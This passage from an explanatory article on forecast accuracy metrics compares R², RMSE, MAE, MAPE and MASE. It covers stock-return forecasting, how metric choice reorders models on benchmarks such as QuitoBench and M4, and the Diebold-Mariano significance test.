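The first sum grows when forecasts and outcomes have the same sign, and the second grows with the size of the forecasts, whether right or wrong. Suppose an entrant's forecasts are the best possible size for the information in them and score 1%. Halving them all would reduce the score to 0.75%, doubling them would reduce it to zero, and tripling them would reduce it to −3%, even though their signs would stay the same. Contestants therefore had a strong incentive to forecast small numbers, which is right if the forecast is meant to be the mean of a very noisy quantity.

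*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) describes zero and the historical mean as well-established benchmarks in finance, but proposes a third for electricity, based on the latest price. The simpler version is the latest price itself. The other, which the paper considers more robust, multiplies that price by a factor that the researchers keep re-estimating.

### Forecasting stock returns

Financial economists usually compare forecasts of the whole stock market with its historical average return. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define the measure as

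R² = 1 − Σ (rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ (rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the market's return in month t above the return on safe short-term government debt, r̂ₜ is the forecast, and r̄ₜ is the average of all returns before that month. Unlike the test mean, r̄ₜ was available to investors at the time.

The historical average is hard to beat. Campbell and Thompson were responding to Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, who had found that it almost always did better than regressions on well-known predictors such as dividends and interest rates. That finding has held up. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that the ratio of dividends to prices is the only standard predictor with robust predictive power out of sample, and that the others all have a negative R².

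Campbell and Thompson improved the regressions with two rules that an investor might sensibly apply. They set a coefficient to zero if it had the opposite sign from what theory suggests, and they set the forecast return of shares over safe debt to zero if it was negative. With both rules, forecasts from the ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%.

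That looks negligible, but they argue that the right comparison is with the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation, and for American shares it was 0.108 a month, or about 1.2% when squared. For an investor who weighs average return against variance, using the forecast raises the average return by a proportion of roughly

R² / (Sharpe ratio)² = 0.43% / 1.2% ≈ 36%

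Part of the gain is a reward for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. Still, it shows why return forecasts can't be judged on a general scale where an R² of 0.8 is good and 0.004 is useless. Campbell and Thompson say a large R² for returns should arouse suspicion, because anyone with such a forecast would be rich.

### Direction and size

Forecasters of returns often report that they predict the direction of the market more often than not, although their R² is negative. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows that the two results are compatible. With directional accuracy DA, the share of periods in which the forecast has the right sign, the formula is

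R² = κ(2 × DA − 1)²

The benchmark is a forecast of no change. The formula assumes that the forecasts minimise MSE given what the forecaster knows, and that getting the direction right is independent of the size of the move. It also assumes that the size of a move is a volatility known in advance multiplied by a random factor independent of all past information. The constant κ is the squared mean of this random factor divided by its mean square, which is about 0.64 for normally distributed returns. Zhang estimates that κ is lower for daily changes in the S&P 500, at 0.55, because very large moves are more common than a normal distribution implies.

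For a forecaster who gets the direction right 55% of the time, the formula gives an R² of 0.55 × (0.10)² = 0.0055, or 0.55%. At 60%, it gives 2.2%. Even a forecaster who always got the direction right would reach only 55%, because they still wouldn't know the size of each move.

An R² of 0.55% for daily forecasts would still be very valuable. It is about ten times the squared daily Sharpe ratio, which is about 0.056% based on Campbell and Thompson's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.374.

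These scores assume forecasts of the best possible size. By the same arithmetic as in the Jane Street contest, a forecaster who is right 55% of the time but makes every forecast three times too large would score −1.65%. Chance can also make the score negative if the correct calls fall on quiet days. Zhang confirmed both effects by testing artificial forecasts of known accuracy on real index data. The weakest assumption is that direction and size are independent. When Zhang made forecasts larger on the days they were right, R² rose well above the formula's value, but he built those forecasts knowing the outcomes and considers such an ability rare.

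### Profits with a negative R²

In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) test whether predictors with a poor R² could still have helped investors. They use 46 published predictors of the American stock market, slightly more than half of which have a negative out-of-sample R². For each one, they simulate a trading strategy that doesn't forecast returns. It buys or sells the market in proportion to how far the predictor is from its past average, choosing the direction that has made money so far, and scales the position to keep the risk roughly constant.

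On average, the strategies earned 0.161% a month beyond what their market exposure explains. That is 4.57 standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A forecast that is right about direction but too large can lower R² even when trading on it is profitable. If a regression forecasts a return of 3% and the market returns 1%, an investor who bought shares on that forecast makes money, but R² falls because the forecast missed by 2 points and a forecast of zero would have missed by only 1. Regressions often produce forecasts that are too large, because a few decades of noisy data give a poor estimate of how strongly returns respond to the predictor.

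Guo and Wachter derive a rule of thumb for the cost:

Expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t

Here t is the number of months available for estimation. They put the average true R² of the 46 predictors at about 0.14%. With 500 months of data the penalty is 0.20%, so the expected score is −0.06% even though the predictors work. With 240 months the penalty is 0.42%. Campbell and Thompson had shown in an earlier version of their paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a genuine and stable predictor is quite likely to do badly out of sample for long stretches.

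Guo and Wachter find that the profits are no longer statistically significant after each predictor's publication, which they take as a sign that investors' trading eliminated the opportunity. The finding supports the view that the predictors contained real information, but it doesn't show that investors can still profit from them.

The result gives no reason to prefer RMSE over R², because a negative out-of-sample R² means that the model's RMSE is higher than the benchmark's. An analyst who screened the 46 predictors by RMSE would have rejected the same ones. Both metrics measure how close a forecast is to the actual value, so an investor who needs only the direction has to evaluate the decisions based on the forecast instead.

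## How far the metric changes the ranking of models

In the shop example, four metrics gave three different winners, but the numbers were chosen to make the metrics conflict. R² and RMSE always rank models the same way on a single test set, so the remaining question is how often MAE, RMSE and the percentage errors disagree on realistic forecasts. A simulation is a better place to start than real data, because its author knows which model is best, and with real data nobody knows that for certain.

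### A simulation with a known best forecaster

In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, each day's value is the square of a normally distributed random number whose variance, σ², changes from day to day. The value averages about 1 but is usually lower, because a few very high days raise the average. A statistician forecasts σ², the mean of that day's distribution, while an optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

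The table gives the average scores, including relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the actual value.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a fraction) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician, forecasting the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
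| Statistician, with a forecast for each metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the three, the statistician has the lowest squared error by a clear margin, the pessimist has the lowest absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

The pessimist's forecast is so close to zero that its absolute error is almost the whole value of the asset, 0.96 on average. The statistician forecasts the mean of a very skewed distribution, which is too high on 68% of days and has an average absolute error of 0.97. By absolute error, forecasting the mean is therefore no better than forecasting almost zero. Relative error divides the absolute error by the forecast, so it favors large forecasts. The optimist's average absolute error of 4.35, divided by the forecast of 5, gives a relative error of 0.87.

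In the last row of the table, the statistician knows the metric in advance. On a day when σ² is 1, the best forecast is 1 for squared error, 0.455 for absolute error, 2.366 for relative error, and as close to zero as possible for percentage error. With these forecasts the statistician beats both rivals on every metric. The statistician knows no more about the series than before, so the earlier defeats came entirely from reporting the mean when a different forecast was best for the metric.

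### Does every metric need its own forecast?

Kolassa has argued that a point forecast can only be "best" for a particular metric. A forecaster who will be scored on several metrics should therefore submit a separate forecast for each. Scoring one set of forecasts on all of them is not very informative.

Suppose two forecasters both know that a die is fair, and one forecasts 2 while the other forecasts 3.5.

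| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 2.27 |
| 3.5 | 71% | 1.71 |

Both forecasters know exactly the same thing about the die and have only reported different features of it, although a reader who took this table as a comparison of two models would see a trade-off between them.

The argument is correct, but ignoring it seems to do little harm on many ordinary series. Makridakis and Hibon, in *Exponential smoothing*, tested this in 1991 on the 1,001 series of the first Makridakis competition. They fitted three smoothing methods with different loss functions, some of which penalised errors in one direction more than the other, then compared the forecasts' accuracy on later data. Contrary to their expectations, the loss function made no difference in the great majority of cases. Smoothing methods have only a few adjustable settings, which probably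 limits how much a different loss can change the forecasts. A large neural network has more freedom to learn the median instead of the mean.

In more recent simulations of nine processes, Ebrahim and colleagues replaced the median forecast of the pretrained network TimesFM-3 with the mean of its nine deciles. MASE changed by no more than 0.01 in seven of the processes. The exceptions were a series with a sudden jump, where MASE rose from 0.835 to 0.875, and intermittent demand, where the median is close to zero and the mean is not.

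### Ten models on payment traffic

QuitoBench, the benchmark built from Alipay's traffic records, allows a direct comparison of MAE and MSE on real data. Xue and colleagues compared ten models on it: five neural networks that they trained on Alipay data, three pretrained models used as released, and two simple statistical baselines.

The table orders the models by their average rank over all series and tasks, once by MAE and once by MSE. The last column instead orders them by their average MAE, without ranking them on each series first.

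| Model | Type | Place by MAE rank | Place by MSE rank | Place by plain average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained on Alipay data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained on Alipay data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained on Alipay data | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained on Alipay data | 7 | 4 | 4 |
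| DLinear | Trained on Alipay data | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. It is 0.733 between the MAE and MSE orderings, which Xue and colleagues take as evidence that their findings do not depend on the metric. This is fair for their main result, since CrossFormer ranks first on both metrics, but the correlation is high largely because of the models at the two ends of the ranking. For the six models between CrossFormer and DLinear, it is −0.26. The two metrics agree on the order of seven of the 15 pairs among those six and disagree on eight, so one metric's ranking of these models is almost no help in predicting the other's.

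Only the three pretrained models drop in the ranking under MSE. Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors. Training may also have contributed, because they trained their own networks to minimise MSE and chose their settings by MSE, while pretrained models often output a median. The benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

Agreement between the metrics also depends on how predictable the series are. Xue and colleagues sorted the series into eight groups by trend, seasonality and forecastability, a measure of how regular a series is. The correlation is 0.976 for forecastable series with a strong trend and weak seasonality. For series with strong trend and seasonality but low forecastability, it is 0.442, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only ten models.

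### How the averaging changes the ranking

The last column of the table does not use squared errors, but it reorders the top eight models exactly as the switch to MSE does. The pretrained models are more accurate than the trained networks when they see at least 576 past values, with an average MAE of 0.250 against 0.296. When they see only 96 values, they do much worse, at 0.455 against 0.343. These large errors count for more in a plain average than in an average of ranks.

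The effect is even stronger for MSE. The models' average MSEs range from 565 to 1,208 in one of the eight groups, which has a strong trend, weak seasonality and low forecastability, and are below 15 in every other group. A plain average of MSE over the whole benchmark would therefore depend almost entirely on that one group. It would put TimesFM-2.5 first and TiRex second, although they are sixth and seventh by MSE rank.

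According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Chris Chatfield re-examined the results of the first Makridakis competition in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings of forecasting methods.

An appendix to *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) compares the rankings of forecasting methods in this retail competition under different metrics. The rank similarity is 0.94 between MASE and RMSSE, which scale each series in a similar way but use absolute and squared errors respectively. It is only 0.68 between MASE and plain MAE, which both use absolute errors but weight the series differently, and 0.26 between plain MAE and MAE weighted by price. The paper warns that these correlations are less reliable for the less stable metrics, but the order of the three figures is plausible.

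The agreement between MASE and RMSSE is surprising for data with so many zeros, where MASE rewards forecasts near zero and RMSSE does not. A likely reason is that M5 entrants knew they would be scored on squared errors, so few would have submitted forecasts near zero. If the organisers had announced MASE instead, many entrants would presumably have submitted different forecasts.

### Close races on M4

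Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, using the competition's official 18-month test period. They scored 26 sets of forecasts, including those of the ten best M4 entrants, by sMAPE and MASE. The same four sets are best on both metrics, and FFORMA, a combination of statistical models, is always first. Below the top four, the order often differs between the two metrics.

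| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 8.05 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.11 | 0.917 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 8.40 | 0.971 |
| AutoETS | 8.45 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 8.50 | 0.939 |

TimesFM-3 is ahead of Chronos-2 on sMAPE and behind it on MASE. The last three methods reverse completely. (AutoETS and AutoARIMA are programs that choose a classical statistical model for each series automatically.)

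The 26 sets of forecasts make 325 pairs. In 25 of these, or roughly one in thirteen, the better method depends on which of the two metrics is used. The two methods in each of those 25 pairs are within 3.5% of each other on both metrics.

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Ebrahim and colleagues ranked 22 of the methods by MASE on each series, ten of them, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, had average ranks that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. So although the two metrics disagree about which of TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 is better, there is little evidence of a real difference between them.

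### Did MAPE change the order?

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated D4, a monthly process with a strong seasonal pattern. The seasonal naive forecast ranks first and TimesFM-3 second under MAPE, but AutoARIMA ranks first under MASE whenever the history has at least 48 observations. They conclude that MAPE's asymmetry between high and low forecasts is enough to cause this reversal.

Their tables don't support this. They give one MAPE for each process, pooled over the four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200), but a separate MASE for each length. Averaging MASE over the four lengths makes the two comparable.

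| Method | MAPE, all lengths | MASE, all lengths | MASE, 24 observations | MASE, average of the longer lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 | 2.28 | 0.93 |
| Combination of three classical methods | 4.54% | 2.00 | 3.08 | 1.64 |
| AutoETS | 4.99% | 2.20 | 3.60 | 1.74 |
| Theta | 7.47% | 3.29 | 4.15 | 3.00 |

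Averaged over all four series lengths, MAPE and MASE rank the six methods in the same order. AutoARIMA falls to third because of the shortest series, which cover only two years. With so little data, it never chose a seasonal model for this process, so it missed the main pattern. The apparent reversal comes from comparing the average over all lengths with results for the longer series.

MAPE's asymmetry could hardly have caused this effect, because the simulated values are around 100 and the better methods' errors are about 2% to 3%. For a lognormal distribution with that much spread, the forecast that minimises MAPE is only about 0.2% below the mean.

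MAPE and MASE can be compared on eight of the nine processes, since MAPE is undefined for intermittent demand. In six of the eight, including D4, the two metrics rank all six methods identically. In another, the combination and the seasonal naive forecast swap places in the middle of the ranking. The best method changes only in a process with a drifting trend, where the top three methods are within about 2% of one another on both metrics. These simulated series stay far from zero, as they must for MAPE to be a reasonable choice.

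### A larger comparison

Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, reviewed the measures that academics and practitioners use most, in three categories (percentage, relative and scaled), and compared forecasting methods under each measure in a large-scale empirical study. When they summarised accuracy by the methods' average ranks, they found only small discrepancies between measures, especially within a category.

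This is good evidence that the metric seldom overturns a ranking on ordinary business and economic series, but the use of ranks makes agreement more likely. MAE, MASE and relative MAE always rank methods the same way on a single series, so they can't disagree if an evaluator ranks the methods on each series before averaging. They can disagree only when someone averages the error values themselves, as QuitoBench does in its plain averages. Ranks also reduce the influence of the few series with huge errors, which decided the RMSE rankings in the first Makridakis competition.

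### When a ranking can change

If two models' absolute errors are each sorted from smallest to largest, and one model's error is smaller at every position, that model has the lower MAE, the lower RMSE, the higher R² and the better score on any other metric that depends only on the size of the errors. These metrics can conflict only when each model has the smaller error at some positions. In the shop example, model C's three exact forecasts are better than any of model A's, but C's largest error is 14 and A's is 10.

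Models have to be compared period by period for MAPE, because an error of the same size raises MAPE more when the actual value is small. If one model's forecast is closer to the actual value than another's in every period, it scores better on all four metrics.

Whether RMSE reverses a ranking by MAE depends on how much the models differ in MAE and in the ratio of RMSE to MAE, which rises when a few errors are very large. RMSE equals MAE multiplied by this ratio, so if a model's MAE is 10% lower than another model's, its ratio must be more than 11% higher for RMSE to reverse their order. If its MAE is half the other model's, its ratio must be more than double. Model C's MAE is 17% lower than A's, but its ratio is 56% higher (2.09 against 1.34), so A has the lower RMSE.

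This explains why the evidence looks contradictory. Gneiting's statistician loses to a constant forecast because the asset's values are extremely skewed and can be close to zero. A forecast of zero can win on intermittent demand for similar reasons. In M4, where the series are far from zero, the only reversals are between methods within a few percent of each other. QuitoBench is in between because some of its traffic series are very hard to predict and produce huge errors. In all the comparisons on real data, the clearly worst models stay at the bottom.

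A large gap between two models on one metric does not guarantee the same ranking on another if one model was built to exploit the first metric. In the intermittent-demand simulation, forecasting zero gave a MASE about a quarter lower than forecasting the historical mean, but the historical mean had the lower RMSSE.

### Testing whether a gap is more than noise

Since most reversals on ordinary data happen in close races, an evaluator needs to know whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The standard tool is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It uses the difference between two models' losses in each period, where the loss L can be any function of the error. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which evaluates pretrained models on economic data, gives squared and absolute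 error as examples. With e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ for the two models' errors in period t,

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

The test divides the average difference, d̄, by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n]

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If the two models are equally accurate on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time.

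The covariances matter because forecasts several periods ahead share the same surprises. If a company forecasts 12 months ahead every month, an unexpected recession affects many consecutive forecasts, so they are not independent evidence. If the correlation between differences falls linearly from 1 to zero over 12 months, the true standard error is about 3.5 times what it would be for independent forecasts, and a gap between models that looks highly significant may be consistent with chance.

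For models A and C in the shop example, each forecast looks one period ahead, so only γ₀ is needed.

| Loss | Differences (A minus C) | Average | DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2, 2, 2, 9, −12 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Squared error | 4, 4, 4, 99, −192 | −16.2 | −0.38 |

MAE favours model C and RMSE favours model A, but neither gap is close to statistically significant. Five periods are far too few for the normal approximation, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic. Still, it suggests that when two metrics disagree over a short test period, a forecaster should collect more data before worrying about which metric is right.

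Ebrahim and colleagues planned to use the test on the M4 data but dropped it because three forecast dates per series gave it too little power. Instead, they compared MASE across series with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of metric. On intermittent demand, a t-test showed TimesFM-3 to be more accurate than the naive forecast at every series length, while the Wilcoxon test showed no difference. The naive forecast had very large errors on a minority of series, which raised its average error, but TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on about two thirds of all the series.

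With enough data, nearly every gap between models becomes statistically significant. In QuitoBench, the difference between CrossFormer and Chronos-2 has a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶, but Xue and colleagues call it negligible because the average difference is only 0.067 standard deviations of the differences between the two models. Yet CrossFormer's average MAE is 11% lower, which might matter a great deal to a company. The standardized difference is small only because the differences vary so much from one series to another.

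### Why MASE suits the test

The econometrician Philip Hans Franses argued in 2016 that MASE fits the Diebold-Mariano test and that several other accuracy measures, including percentage errors, do not. The test assumes that the differences between two forecasts' losses have a stable mean and a finite variance. On a single series, MASE divides every absolute error by the same number. This scales the average difference and its standard error equally, so the test gives the same result for MASE as for MAE.

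MAPE divides each error by the corresponding actual value, so when actual values can come close to zero, the percentage errors may have no finite mean or variance. In Gneiting's simulation, the expected percentage error is infinite for any forecast above zero, so there is no average difference to test.

In the shop example, model A's MAPE is 94 percentage points worse than model B's, almost entirely because of the period with sales of 2 units, but the DM statistic is only 1.03. As sales in that period approach zero, the gap grows without limit, while the statistic approaches 1.12. The extreme period increases both the average difference and its standard error, so model B's lead in MAPE could never be statistically significant on this data, however large it became.

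Franses's objection is strongest for series with values near zero. When actual values stay well away from zero, percentage errors have a finite mean and variance, and the test works for MAPE too. sMAPE can't exceed 200%, so its variance is always finite. The test can reliably show which model has the lower sMAPE, although on skewed data that model's forecasts may not be the more useful ones.
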